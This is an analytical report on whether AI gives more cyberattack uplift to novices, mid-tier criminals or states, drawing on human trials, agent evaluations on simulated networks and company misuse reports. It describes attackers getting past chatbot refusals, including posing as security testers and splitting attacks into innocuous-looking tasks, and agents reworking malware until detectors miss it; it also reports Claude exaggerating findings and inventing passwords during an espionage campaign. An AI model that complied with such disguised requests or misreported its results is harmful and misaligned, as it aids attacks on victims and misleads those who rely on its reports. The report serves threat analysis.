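Many attackers who got leaked code or cheap drones lacked the skill to do much with them. AI may be different because it can supply some of the skill. Researchers have tested this in two ways. In human trials, they give people the same tasks, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. In tests of AI agents, they measure how far the AI gets without a human user.

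### RAND's trial with chatbots

RAND ran a trial with 157 participants for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) from September 2025 to January 2026. Some participants were novices, and others had technical experience, in some cases in cybersecurity. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Participants had eight hours to work on three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps such as exploiting an operating system or finding a flaw.

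AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5 points.

That looks like a larger gain for novices, but the trial was too small to establish it. If the participants fell into four equal groups (novices and technical people, with and without AI) and about half of each group finished, the margin of error on the 13-point difference between the two gains would be about 31 points. Reducing the margin to 13 points would take roughly 900 participants.

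Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. They may also be misleading, because the people who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it, even though RAND randomly assigned who got AI.

In a hypothetical test, two of ten novices finish without AI, each in four hours. In a similar group with AI, the two best novices finish in two hours, and two weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, finish in seven. The average time with AI is 4.5 hours, so AI seems to have slowed novices down, although it helped all four. The average can also overstate the benefit of AI if novices who get poor answers from a chatbot give up, because only the quick successes are then counted. The 2.2 figure could therefore be too low or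 too high.

RAND also found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. It seems to have given them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them much better at the later questions. This kind of help might lead more people to try hacking, but not make many of them good at it.

The chatbots' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access had a request refused, and 40 percent of that half needed three or more follow-up messages.

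### Beginners with AI-written code

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested easier attacks that a beginner might realistically try. They split eight tasks into small steps and asked ten AI models for help with one step at a time. The models rarely refused, even when they recognised the danger in a separate test, and most wrote complete, working code. Experts tend to ask narrow technical questions anyway, so refusals may hinder novices more, at least until novices learn to split up their requests.

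In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval, 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the results task by task, was less conclusive. It gave a 59 percent chance that a random participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The interval was 46 to 72 percent. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were too few for this analysis to detect the effect.

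Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of the gap to the top performers on average. This supports the idea that AI helps the weakest most, but some of the improvement could be chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help. The best performers also had less room to improve. All the participants were novices, so the study can't show how much an expert would have gained.

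### From adviser to agent

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved all of RAND's challenges running the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Each challenge took less than an hour, and together they cost less than $20. The prompts required no knowledge of hacking, and the agent needed very little human help.

A chatbot user has to ask the right question, judge the answer, run the command and work out what went wrong. An agent does all of this itself. An invented example shows why this difference matters so much for novices. An attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A novice gets each step right 90 percent of the time and an expert 99 percent. An AI adviser halves each person's error rate, while an agent working alone is as reliable as the expert.

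| | Novice's chance of finishing | Expert's chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 72% |
| AI as adviser | 19% | 85% |
| AI agent working alone | 72% | 72% |

With an adviser, both people improve by a similar number of percentage points, and the expert stays far ahead. An agent lets the novice catch up with the expert, who gains nothing by handing over the work and would do better to keep control and take advice. These figures are rough because real agents can retry a failed step, but they may help explain why chatbots made so little difference on RAND's harder chains. If a novice gets each step right half the time, and an adviser raises that to 75 percent, the chance of finishing all 32 steps is still only about one in 10,000.

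AI companies have begun to plan for users who contribute almost nothing to an attack themselves. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new attacks on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal". After preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level.

RAND's retest does not quite prove that novices can now do what the agent did, because the researchers ran the agent themselves, and they concede that some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install. They also used newer models as well as an agent instead of a chatbot, so the retest can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's earlier work on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. Still, the improvement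 from almost universal failure in eight hours to success in under one is far too large for these problems to explain.

There is little direct evidence on novices who use AI agents. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed a student with no hacking experience who used an agent system to try to reach the standard of a national hacking contest. One student's results can't show what novices in general would achieve.

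In biology, where someone usually has to do physical work, the evidence that AI helps novices is weaker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several human trials. In one, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory, a trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and the results of another with ten people leaned in AI's favour, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. The paper's own randomised trial had 527 teams and also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Overall uplift was below the preset threshold, and biology was the area of least concern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that false information from the AI about the equipment substantially confused volunteers, while those without AI mostly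 completed the work.

### AISI's 32-step network attack

AISI tests how far an agent can get without a human. Its exercise The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with no passwords and must complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines, to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

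AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10, according to The Decoder. By May, when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with confidence, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

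Later models have done much better. In a comparison reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. AISI has since built a network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

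These prices are within the budget of RAND's lowest tier, OC1. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Open-weight models have weaker safeguards and are cheaper, but they are less capable. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

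Attackers with more money still get further with the same model, because they can buy more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing power produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, so the cost of further progress rises quickly.

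### Defenders and unknown flaws

No one responded to the attacks in these tests. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The results therefore probably overstate how well novices would do against a real company. An experienced intruder knows which actions attract attention and can tell the agent to avoid them, while a novice must rely on the agent to avoid them by itself.

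Zero Energy partly meets this objection because it has software that automatically looks for attacks on each machine, but it has no security staff or AI system to respond to them. AISI also had to turn off some Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended, as Zorz reports. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but warn that such tests are expensive and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) partly did this by using live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time.

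Zero Energy had no planted route, and the models had to do their own security research to get in. This addresses the objection that an exercise with planted flaws cannot show whether an AI would find new ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile systems. For low-tier attackers, however, old flaws may be the more realistic test. The NCSC said in November 2026 that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent AI-assisted attacks it described were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

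### Skilled users may gain more on hard tasks

The best evidence that experts gain more comes from a hacking contest. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Across all skill levels, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it. Among elite teams the ratio was as high as 4.1, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Nobody assigned AI to the teams at random, so the elite teams that used agents may already have been better than the other elite teams, which could explain some of their advantage, though probably not all of it.

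A case reported by SC Media suggests what an expert can add. An AI agent took about 500 actions over an hour looking for the cause of a suspicious event on a real system, and found nothing. A human analyst searched more broadly, found a control page that still had its default password, and got full access in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents can do such work cheaply if they have enough direction and a clear target, but a novice can't easily provide either.

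The contest and RAND's retest are compatible if the gain depends on how hard the task is for the agent. Novices gain more on tasks the agent can finish alone, because they get nearly the same result as experts, while experts gain more on tasks where the agent would get stuck without someone who can get it moving again. For example, an expert might have been able to steer GPT-5.6 Sol through Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra didn't need steering. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably do alone was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. If that growth continues, novices may soon benefit from AI on tasks where only experts do now.

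None of these tests included state operators. RAND's trial was meant to study lower-skilled attackers, and its technical participants were far below the level of an OC5 team. AISI says a human guiding the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) recruited 31 offensive security experts and 31 technical people from other fields, but it tested Llama 3, which is now obsolete. Everyone also worked without the AI for the first hour and with it for the second, so practice could explain some of any improvement. Intelligence agencies may have run better tests on their own staff, but they have little reason to publish the results.

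## Which attackers gain most in reports of real AI misuse?

Real attackers face defenders, need victims worth robbing and risk arrest. The controlled tests left out all three, so reports of real misuse show more about conversion. But the reports rarely show what the attacker could have done without AI, which is also needed to measure uplift.

### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each user's actions to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as phishing or stealing stored passwords. It also gives each account a three-part risk score from 0 to 100.

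| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | The user's intent and apparent skill, links to known attackers, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how easily the user could automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential damage |

For *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic had its model, Claude, grade each user's skill from their prompts and tools. Skill made little difference to how many techniques people used AI for, with the least skilled averaging about 16 and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic's explanation is that AI can now do highly technical work for people who could not do it themselves. Skill also correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation.

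The way the data were collected could produce a similar result even if AI didn't help the weakest attackers most, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. An expert who already knows how to steal passwords doesn't need to ask Claude, so that technique may never appear in his record. The 20 techniques that do appear are only part of what he can do, whereas the 16 in a novice's record may be all the novice can do. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to map. This probably excluded novices who asked two questions and gave up, which raises the novices' average.

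High-risk users differed from the rest mainly in when they used AI during an attack. Two-thirds of the 832 accounts used it to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, since someone already inside a network can do more damage. Still, in 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give less-skilled hackers no help with lateral movement, and Anthropic now says AI can do such work for them.

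Anthropic expects another difference to last longer. The most dangerous users built "scaffolding", software around the model that lets it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. An espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but got the maximum score of 100 because of how it linked them together.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live break-ins, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. The share could also have risen without any increase in dangerous users. If Anthropic had banned 33 riskier accounts in each period, but 67 low-risk accounts in the first and only 26 in the second, the share would have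 risen by the same amount. Anthropic says the number of attackers using AI is growing, so such an extreme case is unlikely, but a milder one is possible.

### Can investigators still tell a spy from an amateur?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further than the account study, arguing that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. A lone political activist, a loose group of data thieves and a Russian espionage operator all used AI agents in similar ways. Each attacked many victims at once, which Anthropic thinks would have taken a team of skilled people a year earlier. It thinks attackers are now easier to tell apart by their aims than by their abilities.

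If an activist and a spy now run similar operations, the activist has probably gained more, because he started with less. But their operations would also look similar if the spy were saving his best tools for harder targets. Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases and that they are not typical of misuse. Someone who tried the same thing as the activist and failed would not be in the report.

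It is also easy to put these attackers in the wrong tier. One Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic describes was much closer to the middle tier than to the low one in skill and organisation, though its two undergraduate members make it sound amateur. Those undergraduates were studying computer and communication engineering, one of them had been an intern at a security company, and the group ran several hacking projects in parallel. Its AI agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month.

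### The case that low-tier attackers gain most

In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence team described an attack that supports the view that low-tier attackers gain most. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud servers and set up AI agents there using a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents scanned other organisations for passwords and access keys, fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without help. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and collected thousands of credentials. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, people usually associate this speed and scale with larger groups that have more resources.

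The attacker in Google's main example of AI helping attackers with few resources may have been an experienced group. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that writes its own malware and has been planting malicious code in widely used software since March 2026. The other two accounts of the campaign don't name an attacker. Even if SecurityWeek is wrong, the attacker was able to break into a cloud system before the AI agents started work.

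The activist in Anthropic's September report is a better example. In spring 2026, this French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The activist avoided paying for Claude by using stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid service. A custom-built scanner searched public software packages for keys and tested which ones worked. For a month, the activist switched between the stolen keys so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners.

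Claude helped the activist write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software that runs many websites. The exploit abused WordPress's installation process to create an administrator account, and it worked on at least four sites. RAND's experts had given an amateur at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day.

Another victim, a platform for managing political campaigns, had left a search function exposed. The activist's AI agents used it to copy about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions. On another site, the activist hid a backdoor among the font files. The activist also tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring the site would reinfect it. At a media outlet, a planted script collected details of thousands of readers' browsers while the activist searched for the editors' logins.

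The activist then built a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from earlier data breaches, including national health identifiers. It was available on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. In total, the activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them.

The activist worked alone with stolen AI access, which clearly puts them in the low band for money and headcount. Their level of skill is much less certain. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious attackers, but gives no evidence of what this person could do beforehand. For example, the idea of tampering with the backups could have come from Claude or from years of experience.

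The man in Ethiopia who left his own CV on a machine he was attacking from is better evidence that people with little skill can succeed. Google reported in November 2025 that underground AI tools had made it easier for unsophisticated attackers to get started, so there may be many more like him. But attackers who get started don't always succeed, and those who bought such a tool and achieved nothing are unlikely to appear in any report.

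### The case that mid-tier attackers gain most

CSIS bases its view on an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike, which expects moderately resourced groups to benefit most from AI. These groups know enough to check an AI model's output and use it, but they used to lack the staff to work quickly on a large scale. Leading states already had the staff, and amateurs can't check the output.

The ransomware group FunkSec shows what can go wrong when attackers don't check AI-written code well. It admitted that AI had written some of its code. Its ransomware had the same encryption flaws as another criminal program, RALord, and CSIS traces the flaws to templates from WormGPT, an AI tool for criminals. Flawed encryption can let victims recover their files without paying. More capable agents would not necessarily solve this problem. An agent can easily tell when its code crashes, but flawed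 encryption is harder to notice because the files still look locked.

The evidence that AI has helped established groups is mixed. CSIS's example of a moderately resourced criminal group is Akira, which has attacked more than 250 organisations with ransomware. But CSIS does not say how many of those attacks used AI or how many would have happened without it.

The North Korean IT workers are a stronger example, because AI removes a specific limit on what they can do. These workers take remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use AI to make fake photos, disguise their faces in video interviews, keep up with messages and do the programming, which lets them hold three or four jobs at once. A worker who could manage only one job before AI would have tripled or quadrupled his income, though CSIS gives no figure for that period.

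CSIS also attributes about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 to the North Korean operations. Most of this can't be wages, since earning that much would take around 20,000 jobs at $100,000 a year. The total must therefore include a great deal of theft, so it is little help in judging what AI added. North Korea is also hard to classify by resources. CrowdStrike counts it as moderately resourced, but if one allegation is right that it spends $400 million or more a year on cyber operations, it could afford many operations in RAND's top band.

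One capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. Claude Code refused at first, but within 40 minutes the attacker had got around the refusal and begun a live attack. The attacker directed every stage, using AI to search hundreds of servers for weaknesses and help improve the exploits more quickly.

This case fits CSIS's argument about skill and Google's argument about resources equally well. By headcount, the attacker belongs at OC2, in the low band. This person succeeded because of technical knowledge, as CSIS would say, and was also a small player operating on the scale of a large one, as Google would say.

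The data thieves in Anthropic's September report are better evidence about established criminals than Akira is. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software supplier and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. The same thief then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

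These criminals often did not understand the systems they were robbing. They gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it. This weakens CSIS's explanation of why the middle tier gains most, because people who don't understand a system can hardly check an AI's work on it. Their advantage over an amateur was probably that they knew which data was worth stealing and how to extort a victim. At least one of them already ran an online shop for stolen payment cards.

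Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also stresses knowledge. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, he attributes the growing risk of large-scale exploitation to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". He doesn't say how much skill is sufficient, and the amount may change with each new model.

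### The rise in attacks since September

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, intended for security testers, use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the rise to how easy the frameworks are to get, to cheap open models, and to illegal resellers of access to commercial models.

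The attacks relied on known weaknesses, but agents search everything, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run, so in minutes they can find a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. In terms of the four kinds of uplift, each attacker can launch more attacks and is more likely to succeed, but can't necessarily attack harder targets. The NCSC's *Annual Review* describes a similar pattern, and its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

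AI can also help criminals exploit unknown flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have prevented that by finding the exploit first. But if Allodi and colleagues' model is right, most criminals will keep using old flaws as long as they still work.

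The NCSC did not say which tier was behind the rise. The low band can easily attack known weaknesses, but active criminal groups have always done so too. The frameworks are "noisy", meaning defenders can easily spot them. This is a bigger problem for amateurs, who are less likely to know how to make an attack harder to detect.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is the framework that has recently worried the NCSC most. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups are using it, and Martin reports that it was allegedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. ARTEX is ready-made scaffolding. Anthropic had called scaffolding the most durable difference between high-risk attackers and the rest, but by September it was warning that anyone could download much of the same scaffolding.

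ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers searched the internet for ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people control the program. They found 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, and 90 percent of these first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

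The removal probably did not cause this growth. News of the attacks was spreading at the same time, and somebody posted an English translation on GitHub the day the original disappeared. By late November, people had copied the translation there more than 6,900 times. The removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but nobody can say whether it would have spread faster without the removal.

The number of consoles also differs from the number of attackers. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to another server counts twice, and many consoles belong to researchers and professional testers. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the count. If nine in ten of those were harmless, attackers would still have about 420. Around three-quarters of the consoles used the default network port, which suggests most users changed very little. Careful attackers can hide their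 consoles from such searches, so the count probably includes too many careless users and too few skilled ones.

Frameworks are also becoming more independent. In its September report, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. Two months later, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had found a framework exploiting known flaws without human input. The controlled tests suggest that this should help novices in particular. But someone still has to turn the stolen data into money, and Anthropic found that people have kept control of both that step and the choice of targets.

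### Who is missing from the reports?

An AI company can ban only the attackers it catches, and it probably catches careless ones more often. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and 100 professionals misuse a model, and the company detects 60 percent of the amateurs but 10 percent of the professionals. It will ban 600 amateurs and 10 professionals, so amateurs will seem to outnumber professionals by 60 to 1, when the true ratio is 10 to 1. The bias could go the other way if the company's investigators spend most of their time on the most dangerous users.

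AI companies can't see people who run open-weight models on their own or someone else's hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a Chinese-linked group of running such models inside hijacked cloud accounts. Attackers without a state's resources can hide from AI companies too, because small open models are free and run on ordinary computers. Data from providers may therefore miss both well-resourced and poorly resourced attackers, and nobody knows which group it misses more. Agencies like the NCSC can learn from victims about attacks that no AI company sees, but victims rarely know how skilled their attacker was.

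Growth figures are hard to interpret without knowing the totals. CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. The increase would look the same if the total number of attacks had not changed and more of the existing attackers had started using AI. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that we can now assume every attacker uses AI and has benefited from it. If so, we can no longer learn who gains most by counting AI users. To compare the tiers, we would need to know how many attackers in each one tried AI, how many succeeded and how many would have succeeded without it.

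Most of these sources also have something to sell. CrowdStrike and Google both sell protection from hackers, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) combines a warning about autonomous attacks with promotion of its own AI defence product. Anthropic's interests are more mixed. Criminal use of Claude embarrasses the company, but reporting it also advertises how capable Claude is and supports Anthropic's policy of giving its strongest tools to defenders first. The NCSC has no products to sell, and its account is the least dramatic. Commercial interests are a good reason to doubt claims about how fast the threat is growing. They matter less for the comparison between tiers, since a security company can sell its products whether the attackers are amateurs or professionals.

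### Few resources or little skill?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating resources and skill as the same thing. Google's claim is about attackers with few resources, while CSIS's argument depends on technical knowledge. The attackers who have most clearly benefited are often people with some knowledge but no team, like the one who broke into the Mexican agencies. AI does the work that a team would otherwise do for them. On RAND's scale they are mostly at OC2, the top of the low band, as were many of the people who profited from leaked malware.

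The argument that low-tier attackers gain most holds if "gains most" means the largest *proportional* gain per attacker and "low-tier" means having little money and few colleagues. An individual who can now do the work of a team gains more in proportion than a crew that already had ten professionals. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the typical novice gains most. We know of a few novices who succeeded, but we don't know how many failed, and LockBit's unpaid affiliates are a reason to suspect that many did.

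The claim that mid-tier attackers gain most is better supported when gain is measured by *extra successful attacks* per attacker. The activist spent a month getting into at least 14 organisations, while one ShinyHunters affiliate reached about 200 through a single supplier. The comparison is rough, because getting one customer's data from a supplier is easier than breaking into that customer, and ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale without AI agents. But established criminals can use almost every additional break-in, which amateurs often can't do. CSIS is therefore probably right about who gains most by this measure, although checking the AI's work now seems to matter less than knowing what to do with the access.

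We can't tell from either case which tier has gained most in total, because that depends on how many attackers each tier has. Even for ARTEX, whose consoles anyone can count, nobody knows how many belong to beginners, gangs or spies.

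## What do states gain from AI capabilities released to everyone?

Groups working for China and Russia have used commercial and open AI models, and the NSA has reportedly used one too. They would have little reason to do so if the leading states already had everything that AI companies sell or give away. A state may have too few skilled hackers, want tools so common that using them doesn't identify the attacker, or have fallen behind a private company. In any of these cases, the state could gain from a release.

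### Too few skilled people

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best evidence that a state can have the skills but still be short of labour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not set out its evidence. MITRE calls the group only "likely China nexus".

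The attackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security companies doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve a break-in or decide what to steal. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

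In one example, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database, copying it and picking out the valuable parts, while a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At the midpoints of those ranges, one person could supervise about 20 such thefts at once.

The campaign had only a handful of confirmed successes. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in theory attack five to ten times as many targets. If checking took up another 10 percent, they could attack about three to five times as many, and people would still have to read the stolen data.

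The attackers relied mostly on free security-testing tools, and nothing suggests that Claude gave them a technique that Chinese hackers lacked. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. So in a narrow sense, the state already had the capability. But it used the servers of an American company, Anthropic, which could watch the activity and eventually noticed it, banned the accounts and warned the victims. A group with plenty of trained staff would have had less reason to take that risk, unless it was only experimenting.

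Nobody outside the group knows how many of the 30 organisations the same people could have broken into without AI. The campaign therefore shows that AI can replace a great deal of skilled labour, but not how many extra break-ins the state achieved by using it.

### Tools that point to nobody

Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as distinctive code, language mistakes and working hours. CSIS warns that AI makes attackers' code more alike, removes their language mistakes and varies the timing of their operations. A tool that everyone uses also makes attackers harder to tell apart.

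Suppose investigators think there is a 20 percent chance that a certain state was behind a break-in. If they find malware that this state uses 50 times as often as the other suspects do, the chance rises to about 93 percent. If they find a tool that all the suspects use equally often, it stays at 20 percent.

A state can therefore gain from a release even if it already had an equally good secret tool. The secret tool can't provide this kind of cover because nobody else uses it. As more criminals and amateurs adopt the public tool, its use reveals less about any one attacker. The argument that releases mainly help low-resource attackers is based only on what each attacker can do, so it leaves out the lower risk of being held responsible.

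Cover helps an attacker less when the choice of targets reveals who the attacker is. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking operator called "JackPoterz", whose group attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state, because its methods and targets fitted Russian espionage. The group also spent several days taking apart the software of a stolen drone vision system to learn its parts, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product, which few criminals would do.

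The group's iPhone malware was DarkSword, which surveillance companies and other suspected state groups had already used, and its WhatsApp spying relied partly on a free software library. But most of its toolkit was custom-made, so the case is better evidence about labour than about shared tools. AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware. If so, the agents changed the code, rebuilt it and tested it until the products no longer detected it, so the group could use the malware again.

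Before AI, a state's programmers had to do this work every time defenders learned to recognise a tool. Forcing them to repeat it is one of the main ways defenders make spying take more effort. Automating the work could also make attribution harder, because malware that keeps changing is harder to link to earlier attacks by the same group. Anthropic had an advantage in attribution because it could watch the group at work inside Claude, while a victim usually sees only what the attackers leave behind.

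### LAMEHUG, where AI added little

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team identified LAMEHUG, malware used by the Russian state group APT28 (Fancy Bear). LAMEHUG sent ready-made prompts to an AI model, which wrote the commands for exploring the victim's computer, whereas ordinary malware carries its commands with it. CrowdStrike (2026) says the group used LAMEHUG to automate reconnaissance and document collection. The model was an open-weight coding version of Qwen2.5, according to TechBriefly's *CrowdStrike AI-enabled cyberattacks surge 89% in one year* (2026).

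CrowdStrike found no meaningful increase in the effectiveness or sophistication of APT28's LAMEHUG malware from its use of a language model, CSIS reports. This is unsurprising because APT28's programmers could easily have written the commands to list a computer's files and copy documents themselves. Generating new commands each time may have helped the malware avoid detection, but the model was too big to hide inside it, so LAMEHUG had to contact the model over a network, which gave defenders another sign to look for.

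LAMEHUG is the clearest case of a state gaining little from a public AI model because it already had the skill. The JackPoterz group also had the skill, but its AI agents took over a recurring task, while LAMEHUG saved APT28 a task it needed to do only once. LAMEHUG also used a different model, a small open one from 2024, so its case doesn't show what a state would gain from the much stronger models of 2026.

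### When a company is ahead of the agencies

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in AI's ability to develop exploits (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

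The gain in *finding* flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

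This distinction affects which states would gain. An agency with a long list of flaws and too few people to turn them into exploits would benefit a great deal from Mythos Preview, while one with plenty of exploit writers that was running out of flaws to exploit might have done nearly as well with earlier models.

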